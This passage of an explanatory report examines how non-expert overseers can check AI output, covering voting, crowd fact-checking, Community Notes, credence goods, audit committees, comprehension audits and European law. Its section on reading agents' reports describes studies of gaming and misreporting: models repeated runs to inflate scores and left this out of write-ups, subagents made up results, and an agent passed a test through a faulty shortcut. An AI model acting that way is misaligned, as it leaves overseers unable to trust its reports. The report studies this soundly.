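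Monash Business School reports that the AI label widened the "grading fairness gap" by 22%. That figure is a relative change in the difference between how teachers treated harsh and lenient errors. It is hard to apply to oversight because it doesn't measure the share of harsh grades that teachers let stand.

The teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade were younger, had postgraduate qualifications or described themselves as confident with technology. The researchers couldn't assign these traits at random, so something else about these teachers may explain the pattern. Still, the pattern is a reason not to choose someone as an overseer just because they are comfortable with AI. General confidence with technology is different from the programmers' knowledge that a particular system loses track after an hour.

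A pharmacist might give a cautious dose the benefit of the doubt, as teachers did with strict grades. That would be a mistake with a blood thinner, because too low a dose is also dangerous. If the administrator wants the pharmacist's own judgment, she could ask him for a dose before showing him the AI's, or not tell him who wrote the protocol. Megalokonomou thinks warning people that AI can be wrong isn't enough, and that training should show them how and when their own judgment is likely to fail. The researchers are developing such a course for teachers.

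The table compares the different kinds of knowledge. Where no experiment directly measured what overseers catch, the second and third columns give what seems likely from the evidence above.

| Kind of knowledge | Errors it helps people catch | Errors they still miss | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific training in another field | Mismatched units, faulty logic | Wrong facts or methods specific to the field | Good on answering hard questions, absent on reviewing answers |
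| A neighbouring occupation | Output that doesn't suit its purpose or its users | Faults in specialist detail | One small experiment, which measured producing work |
| Research methods | Missing control groups, tests on the wrong patients | False claims with respectable evidence behind them | Mixed, with little sign of an advantage in predicting replications |
| Interactional expertise | Claims that specialists would dispute | Errors that only doing the work would reveal | Weak, from tests of one person's conversation |
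| The AI system's typical faults | Drift in long sessions, unrequested changes | Mistakes in an unfamiliar subject | Weak, from interviews without catch rates |
| What a particular verdict was based on | Visible faults, when there is a correct example to compare | Faults with no such example | Moderate, from large samples of people but only a few AI errors |
| More experience of the same task | More of the faults that beginners overlook | Cases where the AI's judgment is better than their own | Moderate, and it depends on the task |
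| Full expertise | Most of the errors above | Errors they recognise but leave alone because an AI made them | One large randomised experiment, on grading |

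## Combining overseers who each know a part

The administrator could ask the nurse, the statistician and the technician each about the part of the protocol they understand. This works if each person is reliable about that small part. She could also put the whole question to all three and count the votes, which works if people are right about it more often than wrong and don't all make the same mistakes.

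### Specialists who can only say no

Suppose an AI system classifies patients' chest pain as a heart, lung, stomach or muscle problem. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can say that it isn't the heart. This is a complementary label, which marks one option as wrong without identifying the right one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such labels.

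For each patient, the hospital picks one of the four specialists at random and asks whether the problem lies in their field. If the specialist says yes, the hospital has the full answer. If the specialist says no, the hospital checks whether the AI chose the option the specialist ruled out.

Let A be the AI's accuracy, K the number of options, and s the share of these "no" cases in which the AI chose the ruled-out option. The AI can do that only when it is wrong, which happens in a share 1 − A of cases. The specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of the K − 1 wrong options, so the chance that it is the one the AI chose is 1/(K − 1). Therefore:

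s = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

A = 1 − (K − 1)s

Yin and colleagues write the result as (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where q is the share of cases in which the AI avoided the ruled-out option. Replacing q with 1 − s gives the formula above.

Suppose the specialists rule out one option for each of 300 patients, and the AI had chosen the ruled-out option for 15 of them. Then s is 5%, and the AI's accuracy is about 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 85%. This is lower than 95% because the AI could avoid the ruled-out option and still choose one of the other two wrong ones.

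A ruled-out option carries less information than a full answer, so the estimate is less precise. With n labels, its variance is (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n, compared with A(1 − A)/n for full answers. In the example, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points instead of 2.1. To match the precision of full answers, the hospital would need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many labels, which is about 3.4 times in the example. With 16 options and an AI that is right 20% of the time, it would need 71 times as many.

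The researchers tested the method on multiple-choice questions with known answers, using two small OpenAI models. The table gives averages over three runs, each with 300 ruled-out options (120 for GPQA).

| Questions | Options | Accuracy by the full answer key | Estimate from ruled-out options | Typical standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing) | 4 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 2.7 points |
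| GPQA (science) | 4 | 59.5% | 59.2% | 9.4 points |
| MATH (mathematics) | 5 | 44.2% | 48.4% | 7.7 points |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 10 | 78.0% | 77.0% | 8.0 points |

The averages are close, but a single run could easily be far off. On a small set of Japanese financial reports, where the model had to pick one of 16 industries, the estimate was 11% with a standard error of 16 points, making it nearly useless. Combining ruled-out options with some full answers gave steadier estimates. The ruled-out options also guided software that designs AI workflows, and those workflows beat hand-designed ones on three sets of questions.

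No specialists took part in these experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the labels from the answer keys, so they tested the statistics but not whether real cardiologists can reliably rule out heart disease.

The method also measures how often the AI is right overall, rather than whether a particular answer is right. If the AI says that a patient has a heart problem, the administrator should ask a cardiologist. But if the administrator chooses specialists at random, their labels don't depend on what the AI said, so the hospital can use the same labels to compare several AI systems.

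### When the ruled-out options are uneven

The formula fails if some wrong options are more likely to be ruled out than others. Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time, but the specialists only rule out obviously wrong options, which the AI also seldom chooses. If the ruled-out option matches the AI's choice in a tenth of its errors instead of a third, s falls to 1.5% and the estimate rises to 95.5%. If the specialists rule out the most tempting wrong option, and it matches the AI's choice in half of the errors, the estimate falls to 77.5%. Yin and colleagues therefore have the software choose which option to ask about. A hospital that asked whichever specialist was free could lose this protection.

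Specialists' mistakes also distort the estimate. If they wrongly reject one in ten of the cases that belong to their own field, the estimate in this example drops to about 77%, because the formula counts some of the AI's right answers as errors.

The method also needs a question with a fixed list of options that belong to different specialists. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended work fits this pattern, such as tracing a software fault by asking each engineering team to confirm that it isn't in their component. But a fault can lie in how two components work together. A kidney specialist and a specialist in old age might each approve their own rule in the dosing protocol, and the 82-year-old with weak kidneys would still get both reductions at once.

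### Counting votes

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out what happens when people vote on a question with two possible answers. If each of nine people is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least five are right is:

chance of a correct majority = sum, for k from 5 to 9, of C(9, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ

C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right. The table gives the result for groups of different sizes.

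| People voting | If each is right 60% of the time | If each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Voting can make a group very reliable when its members are slightly better than chance, but it makes the group reliably wrong when they are slightly worse.

How reliable a majority is depends more on its margin than on the number of advisers. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time on average, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8 to 6, which is no better than two such advisers who agree. Some dissent is normal even on a reliable panel. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is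 almost certain to be right, yet at least two will dissent in about 61% of cases.

The same arithmetic shows when a group of non-experts should overrule an AI system on a yes-or-no question. If each person is right 60% of the time, the odds that one person is right are 1.5 to 1, and the odds that a majority leading by m votes is right are 1.5ᵐ to 1. An AI system that is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1. A lead of seven votes gives odds of about 17 to 1 and a lead of eight gives about 26 to 1, so the people voting against the AI would need to outnumber those voting for it by at least eight. This assumes that each person's errors are independent of everyone else's and of the AI's.

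Berger and colleagues tested a much smaller vote on their ten datasets. One person and the AI judge a case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Using judgments people had already made without help, they calculated that this would beat showing people the AI's advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

The vote did better because it accepted more of the AI's correct answers, but it was worse at stopping the wrong ones. When the AI wrongly contradicted the first person, the second person rejected its answer 47% of the time, whereas people who saw the AI's advice rejected it 80% of the time. People often get the same cases wrong as the AI does. An overseer who cares most about rare, dangerous errors might therefore prefer to show people the AI's advice, even though that method is less accurate overall.

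### What makes people wrong together

People can make the same mistakes without speaking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters usually share evidence, concepts and methods, and that these common causes link their errors. If a witness lies convincingly, jurors who vote in secret may still all believe the lie.

Suppose that each person is right 70% of the time on three quarters of questions, but only 30% of the time on the rest because of a common misconception. Each person is then right 60% of the time overall. A majority vote of nine such people would be right 70% of the time, not far below Condorcet's 73%. But a vote of 101 would be right only 75% of the time, compared with 98% if their errors were independent. The 101 voters would get nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the questions affected by the misconception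 wrong, so adding more voters would not help. The weighted vote in the debate study by Carro and colleagues had the same weakness. It was usually wrong in groups where most people started with a false belief.

A persuasive AI argument can have the same effect as a lying witness. If nine people read the same convincing argument for a wrong dose, and each then has a 40% chance of being right, their majority will be right only 27% of the time, even though nine signatures on the protocol would look much more reassuring than one.

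*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that AI advice made people's choices more alike, even though the AI tended to tell them what they wanted to hear. That isn't necessarily bad, because the advice seems to have worked partly by informing them. But once people have read the same advice, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Discussion can have a similar effect. According to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, people who learn others' estimates usually move towards the most common ones, so a biased group can end up agreeing more closely on a wrong answer.

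The administrator can avoid some of this by collecting everyone's answers before they see the AI's or one another's. She can also check how often her reviewers disagree. Sasahara and colleagues point out that independent reviewers of a given accuracy should disagree at a predictable rate. If hers disagree much less often, they may be making the same mistakes, or the questions may just be easy.

### Crowds against professional fact-checkers

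The best evidence on how well groups of laypeople perform comes from fact-checking news articles. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), 1,128 Americans each rated the accuracy of 20 articles from a set of 207 that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. They read only the headline and opening sentence of each article, while three professional fact-checkers researched all 207.

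All three fact-checkers gave the same verdict on only 49% of the articles, and the correlation between their accuracy ratings averaged 0.62. When laypeople could see who had published the article, the average rating from eight of them, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. With 22 laypeople, the correlation was 0.66. This comparison somewhat favours the crowd, because an average of three fact-checkers is steadier than any one of them. Still, ten ratings cost about 90 cents per article, and the laypeople had done no research.

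Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Moderating with the Mob*. They had people rate 135 popular stories from low-quality sources within 72 hours of publication, often before any fact-checking organisation had looked at the story. *A Modest Ox* (2021), a Tech Policy Press article by some of the same researchers, reports that simple votes of ordinary people matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict less than 63% of the time. A single fact-checker matched the others' most common verdict 72.8% of the time. Limiting the crowd to people who knew a lot about politics raised its agreement rate only to 64%.

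The two studies differed in several ways. Many of the articles that Allen and colleagues used were months or years old, so the facts were better established, and some came from mainstream publishers. Tech Policy Press mentions unpublished work by the same researchers in which people were much better at judging mainstream articles than articles from low-quality sources.

*Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) used articles from both studies to test whether research helps. One group just read the article, a second had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found, and a third reviewed links the searchers had submitted. Searching worked best, and the average rating of 16 or more searchers predicted a journalist's rating better than the average of three other journalists did.

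Research didn't help the freelancers in *Confirmation bias* beat the AI, but they had read its answer first and worked alone. The searchers started without an answer, and the researchers averaged their ratings. The questions were also very different. More people dropped out of the searching group or failed its entry test, so those who remained may have been unusually careful. People who reviewed the links did worse than the searchers, perhaps because they had all seen the same few links.

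Crowds also do worse on claims that professional fact-checkers disagree about. In Allen and colleagues' study, 26 laypeople classified 82.6% of articles correctly when the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74.2% when they weren't. A crowd is therefore least dependable when a story is new, its source is poor or fact-checkers disagree.

### Community Notes

The social network X uses crowds on a much larger scale. In its Community Notes programme, users write short corrections to misleading posts, other users rate them, and X displays the notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the formula behind X's main scoring system:

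predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous the rater usually is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is. The last term, fᵤfₙ, measures how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. If only one political side likes a note, this term accounts for most of the approval and iₙ stays low. A note generally needs an iₙ of at least 0.40, so the system discounts political loyalty, a common cause of error, but it can't discount a misconception that both sides share.

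The notes that X displays are usually accurate. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. But X displays only about 9% of the notes people write, and these appear on average 26 hours after the post, when most of its eventual audience has already seen it.

The system is slow partly because it treats each new note as if it had about nine ratings of zero. A note with nine real ratings must score about 0.80 after adjustment for the raters' habits and viewpoints, while a note with 36 needs only 0.50. Laprevotte found 178,783 notes that had met every other main requirement and would reach the required score if they kept getting similar ratings. Among those old enough to follow up, 44% got no ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

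*Fact-check?* (2026) allows a rough estimate of the share of inaccurate posts the system catches. It examined 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to check. X displayed a critical note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged inaccurate and 1.6% of those it judged accurate. If Grok's verdicts were right, the first figure would be the system's catch rate and the second its false alarm rate.

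Requiring agreement across viewpoints can also keep accurate notes off the most divisive posts. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used an AI model to score how misleading posts were, from 0 to 1. Posts with a displayed note averaged 0.73, and posts whose notes were still waiting for ratings averaged 0.72. A reader who assumes that a post without a note is accurate will often be wrong.

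AI systems now write some of the notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) cites an analysis in which raters approved a higher share of AI-written notes than of human-written ones. The approval rate doesn't show whether the AI-written notes are more accurate or just more convincing.

The crowd also relies on professionals. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that one note in twenty refers explicitly to a fact-checking source, and that the share is higher on sensitive subjects. If the administrator asked nine colleagues to look up the kidney dose and vote, they would mostly look for figures published by specialists. If they all misread the same page in the same way, their vote would be no more reliable than one person's answer.

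## Managers, boards and the legal duty of competence

Colleagues who look up a dose and vote on it mostly pass on what specialists have written. Organisations usually employ the specialists instead and put someone in charge of them. For example, a hospital's chief executive is responsible for brain surgery, radiation safety and payroll software, but usually can't do the work in any of these areas.

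### Supervising work one cannot do

In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979), the management scholar William Ouchi described three ways for organisations to control work. A manager who knows how the work should be done can watch people do it. If she doesn't know but can measure the results, she can set targets. If she has neither that knowledge nor a way to measure the results, the organisation has to choose people carefully and train them until they share its standards. Ouchi called this clan control.

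Hospitals oversee pharmacists largely through clan control, because they can rely on a pharmacist's training and licence. An AI system has no comparable history, so a hospital administrator has to rely more on targets or on paying someone else to monitor it.

Targets can mislead a manager who sees only the numbers. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that surgeons and hospitals responded partly by choosing healthier patients, and that outcomes got worse for sicker ones. An administrator who looked only at the published rates could have thought the surgery had improved.

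She can also commission an audit, in which a specialist inspects a sample of the work, or ask for a second opinion on a single case. Or she can set an escalation rule that sends certain cases to a specialist. For example, a pharmacist might have to approve the dose for anyone over 80 with weak kidneys. She can enforce this rule without knowing any pharmacology, but whoever writes it has to know that age and kidney function affect the dose.

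### Whether the boss should know the work

Amanda Goodall, a leadership researcher in London, argues that organisations do better under leaders who have excelled at the organisation's main work. For *Physician-Leaders and Hospital Performance* (2011), she traced the careers of the 300 chief executives of the 100 top-ranked American hospitals in each of three fields (cancer, digestive disorders and heart care). Quality scores were about 25% higher at hospitals run by doctors. In 2019, Tasi, Keswani and Bozic compared the largest American hospitals and also found higher quality ratings at those run by doctors, but no difference in profit margins.

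Neither study shows that the doctors caused the difference, and Goodall says so about hers. Good hospitals can choose whom they hire, and doctors may prefer to run hospitals that are already good. The Mayo Clinic and the Cleveland Clinic, which regularly come near the top of these rankings, have a long tradition of doctors as chief executives. The rankings also drew partly on a survey of specialists, who may think better of a hospital run by a doctor. Goodall's sample contained only highly ranked hospitals, so we can't tell from it whether a doctor would improve a bad one.

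Sport provides somewhat better evidence, because teams change their leaders often. Goodall, Kahn and Oswald (2011), in *Why Do Leaders Matter?*, studied American professional basketball and found that teams won more under coaches who had been outstanding players. The improvement appeared within a year of the new coach's arrival. A team's current success can't have caused its coach's earlier playing career, but a team already improving may find it easier to hire a famous former player.

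*Boss Competence and Worker Well-Being* (Artz, Goodall and Oswald, 2017) is more relevant to overseeing work one can't do. It used surveys of about 35,000 workers in the United States and Britain, some of whom said whether their supervisor could do their job if necessary. The supervisor's competence predicted job satisfaction better than anything else in the data. Among workers who stayed in the same job, satisfaction also rose when their supervisor's competence rose.

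These studies measured rankings, wins and satisfaction, not how many mistakes the leaders caught. An expert boss may help mainly by attracting good staff, keeping them and knowing what they need. Those benefits wouldn't help someone overseeing AI, who needs to know when the output is wrong.

### Financial experts on audit committees

Audit committees do work that is much closer to AI oversight. An audit committee is a small group of directors who check a company's accounts and deal with its outside auditors. They didn't prepare the accounts, they meet only a few times a year, and some have no training in accounting. A restatement, in which a company corrects errors in its published accounts, shows that the errors got past the committee.

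Abbott, Parker and Peters (2004), in *Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements*, matched 88 American companies that had restated their accounts in the 1990s with similar companies that hadn't. Restatements were less likely where at least one audit committee member was a financial expert. Agrawal and Chadha (2005), in *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals*, matched 159 restating companies in the same way and also found fewer restatements where an independent director with financial expertise sat on the board or the audit committee. They described the effect as large. Unlike Abbott and colleagues, they found no benefit from the committee's independence alone.

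A matched study can exaggerate the protection an expert offers, because half of its companies were chosen for having restated. Suppose 60% of the restating companies had no expert, compared with 40% of the others, and only 1% of all companies restate in a given year. The risk would then be about 1.5% a year without an expert and 0.7% with one. The expert would halve the risk, but a company would need one for more than a century, on average, to avoid a single restatement.

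The direction of causation is also uncertain. Experts have reputations to protect and may refuse to join a company whose accounts look doubtful, while a company with something to hide may not want them. Both would make experts look more useful than they are, whereas a new expert who discovers an old error can cause a restatement, which makes experts look less useful.

The kind of expertise seems to matter. DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005) studied 702 appointments of outside directors to audit committees and found that share prices rose when the new director had accounting expertise, but not when the director's financial expertise came from other work, such as running a company. Investors' opinions are weak evidence about who catches errors, but Cohen, Hoitash and colleagues (2014) used restatements as one of their measures and found that committee members who knew both accounting and the company's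 industry did better than those who knew only accounting.

In AI oversight, the nearest equivalent of the accounting expert is someone who can do the work the AI does. The hospital's board could include a member with pharmacy training, much as a company's board includes a member who can read its accounts. Nobody has tested whether boards with such members stop more AI errors.

### Buying advice one cannot judge

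A manager who pays for an audit or a second opinion has to trust whoever sells it. Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer can't judge, even afterwards, whether she got what she needed. Sellers of credence goods can do too much work, do too little, or charge for work they haven't done.

For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues took 348 taxi rides in Athens, posing as locals, Greeks from elsewhere or foreigners. Drivers took longer detours when passengers seemed not to know the city and manipulated the bill when passengers seemed not to know the fares, so they cheated in the way each passenger was least likely to notice.

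Buyers who aren't spending their own money fare worse. In a later Athens experiment, passengers who mentioned that their employer would repay them were about 17% more likely to be overcharged. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) took computers with a simple memory fault to 61 repair shops in Austria. The average bill was about €70, but it rose to about €129 when the customer mentioned having insurance. The shops replaced more parts than necessary and charged for more hours. An administrator who spends her hospital's money seems to be in much the same position as an insured customer.

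Medical training and professional ethics don't remove the problem. For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Zurich. More than a quarter recommended treatment, and dentists with open appointments did so more often. Sincere disagreement may explain some of these recommendations, but it probably wouldn't depend on how busy the dentist was.

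*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) compared possible remedies in a laboratory experiment in which 936 people traded as buyers and sellers. In theory, either liability or verifiability should make the market efficient. Under liability, a seller must provide at least what the buyer needs. Under verifiability, the buyer can see which service she received, so the seller can't charge for a different one. In the experiment, liability helped a great deal, but verifiability hardly helped at all. Letting sellers build a reputation made little difference. Competition lowered prices, but didn't make the market more efficient unless sellers were also liable.

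Liability was unusually strong in that experiment because the rules prevented sellers from providing too little. In a real dispute, the buyer has to prove that the seller provided too little, which is what she couldn't judge in the first place. A hospital's contract could make its AI supplier pay for wrong doses, but the hospital would still need a pharmacist to find them.

Field experiments on the other remedies are discouraging. Henry Schneider (2012) took a car with known faults to American garages, posing sometimes as a possible regular customer and sometimes as someone about to move away. Garages missed faults and recommended needless repairs in both cases, and he found little sign that the hope of repeat business improved their work. Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Value of Second Opinions*, had customers tell computer repair shops what another expert had diagnosed.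 The shops didn't repair more computers successfully or charge less.

That experiment tested whether sellers behave better when they know about a second opinion, not whether the opinion helps the buyer, who can still learn from a disagreement. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016) found that sellers in a laboratory market recommended less unnecessary treatment when buyers could consult somebody else. A manager may get more from a second opinion if the person who gives it can't also sell her the repair.

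### Reading an AI agent's report

An AI agent that has worked for days usually gives its manager a report. The agent doesn't earn a commission, as a mechanic might, but its report can still make the work look better than it was.

In a test by the research group Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors to invent a new way of training language models. Epoch compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after Epoch allowed for its slower training and excluded gains from outside the task's scope. Fable 5's method didn't help.

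The write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would produce a higher score, and their transcripts show they recognised that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both.

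Suppose a method has no effect, so scores average 50 with or without it, and chance varies each run's score with a standard deviation of two points. The best of ten runs will average about 53.1, and the best of 20 about 53.7. A report that gives only the best run will therefore show, on average, a gain of more than three points from a method that does nothing.

A manager who knows nothing about training language models can still ask how many runs an AI agent did and what their average result was, once someone has told her to ask. She should have someone count the runs in the log, since the agent may leave some out of its reply.

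A truthful report can also describe poor work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, one scored 2 and the other scored 1, and both reviewers were clear that they would reject them.

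The agents did all the engineering without help, ran hundreds of experiments and reported failures openly. Kirgis and colleagues found no misreported results in the final drafts, although subagents had made up or misrepresented results five times before the main agents caught them. But the agents showed poor judgment. They tested their best ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them within hours, and presented the failures as findings. One tried a few signals inside a model, found none useful, and argued that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

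A manager without research training could have spotted some of these faults. The second column of the table is a judgment based on the reviews and logs, because the study didn't test non-experts.

| Fault in the agents' work | Who could probably have spotted it |
|---|---|
| Papers ran onto a tenth page, despite a limit of nine | Anyone |
| More than half of the budget for model use was left over | Anyone who could see the account |
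| One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five | Anyone who read the plan and the log |
| Small, hand-picked or artificial datasets | Someone trained in research methods |
| "These signals failed, so none will work" | Someone trained in research methods, or a careful reader |
| The result added little to earlier papers | A specialist |

The faults in the first three rows are reasons to ask questions, but they wouldn't have shown that the research was bad, since a good paper can also run over its page limit.

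The agents also had AI reviewers, whose verdicts show how a summary can mislead. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the experts' objections. But it listed the serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether that reviewer would have rejected good papers just as consistently.

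The study has obvious weaknesses. It covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the researchers are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without human help, which they disclose. Repeating one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same faults. Stronger models have come out since, and Owen and Bye note that progress has been exceptionally fast, so newer models may fail less badly. Even so, managers will probably still find it hard to tell a thorough report from a good one.

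### Right results from wrong methods

Checking results can miss a faulty method even when the checker has the right answer. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that tests AI agents on routine analysis (*The Oversight Fallacy*, 2026). One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the flies. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. On another group of flies, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer.

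Reviewing an agent's steps takes so much time that few managers could do it for every report. Passi and Singh describe a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling more than 7,000 words, to find which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the researchers behind the two rejected papers spent over a hundred hours analysing logs.

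A specialist can make oversight easier by choosing a few signs to watch. In the same laboratory, the lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn, and a non-biologist could learn to check that in a minute. But the plot would still look right if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame. This error can occur when data passes between a programming language that counts from 0 and one that counts from 1.

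### Auditing what people understand

While the managers in these examples try to check the AI's work, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose checking whether people understand it. They worry that staff at AI companies, where models now write most of the code, may approve work that nobody has understood. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

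In a comprehension audit, independent auditors pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it. The process has six stages:

1. The auditors learn how the company works, much as new technical staff would.
2. They follow its projects and watch for signs of declining attention, such as fewer comments from human reviewers.
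3. They choose what to audit, partly at random and partly where they suspect a problem.
4. They study the work, then hold a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, at short notice so that nobody can cram. Staff may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions.
5. They grade the team, which can appeal, and the company must fix any failure.
6. They report trends to the company's leaders and revise the grading standards.

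Nobody has to understand everything, but at least one person on the team must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. The team needs a deep understanding of the design, the software and the process, and reasonable familiarity with the results. It doesn't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, since often nobody in the industry can. The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team shows that it understands the work. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release anything.

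Random audits would find a widespread problem quickly. If a quarter of all projects would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one in twenty would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

Bodkin and colleagues support their concern with data on public AI software projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of the earlier rate for changes with signs of AI use and to 46% for other changes. The typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code by the end of that period, so the rate could have fallen even if reviewers were writing as many comments as before.

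No company has tried the audits yet, and the grading standards are untested. Auditors must be as qualified as subject experts, and few organisations have such people. Auditors who depend on an AI company for fees or access may be reluctant to fail it. There is also no evidence that people who pass will catch more errors. Someone can explain a system well and still overlook a fault in it, or leave it uncorrected, as the Greek teachers did with harsh AI grades.

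A non-expert manager can't pass such an audit herself, but she could commission one. The administrator might ask the pharmacist who approved the AI's protocol to explain, with a day's notice and no AI help, why it halves the dose for patients with weak kidneys. A second pharmacist would have to judge his answers. The administrator would then learn whether anybody in the hospital understands the protocol, which she can't tell from having signed it herself.

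### The EU AI Act

Two articles of the EU's AI Act deal with human oversight of high-risk systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, education and credit. Article 14 requires the companies that develop these systems to design each one so that the people overseeing it can understand its relevant capabilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support (European Commission, *Article 26*).

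The Act doesn't specify how much competence overseers need, or in what. Bodkin and colleagues note that Article 14 leaves the extent of understanding poorly specified. A hospital might argue that its administrator is competent because she completed the supplier's course on the software. A patient's lawyer might reply that someone who can't tell a right dose from a wrong one isn't competent to oversee doses. Passi and Singh would side with the lawyer, since they advise organisations to give overseers time, training, authority and domain expertise. The position paper *The Human Oversight Fallacy* goes further, arguing that the Act's whole idea of oversight rests on doubtful assumptions about human judgment and what people are in a position to know.

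These duties don't apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them when it amended the Act in July 2026. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and credit, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Dosing software that counts as a medical device would probably fall under the 2028 date, while a protocol drafted with a general chatbot may not be covered.

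The same amendment weakened a broader duty to make sure staff know enough about AI, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. This duty was one of the few that concerned what staff know, although general knowledge of AI wouldn't make anyone competent to judge a dose.

### "Meaningful" involvement in data protection law

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan (Article 22). An organisation can avoid this rule by having a person take part in the decision. Under regulators' 2018 guidelines, this counts only if the oversight is meaningful rather than "a token gesture" and is carried out by someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision".

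The guidelines don't define competence either, but they do make it harder to rely on a signature. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By that reasoning, a manager's approval may count for little if she nearly always follows the system's recommendation.

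Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. To judge this, organisations must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement are meaningful. The Act sets no test of the reviewer's knowledge.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), offers a stricter standard, though it says it gives no legal interpretation. For its own purposes, it defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. By that definition, an overseer whose changes lower accuracy isn't providing meaningful oversight, however conscientious she is. The EDPS also warns that people who feel unqualified may defer to a system's apparent expertise, even where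 human judgment is necessary.

### The FDA's test of independent review

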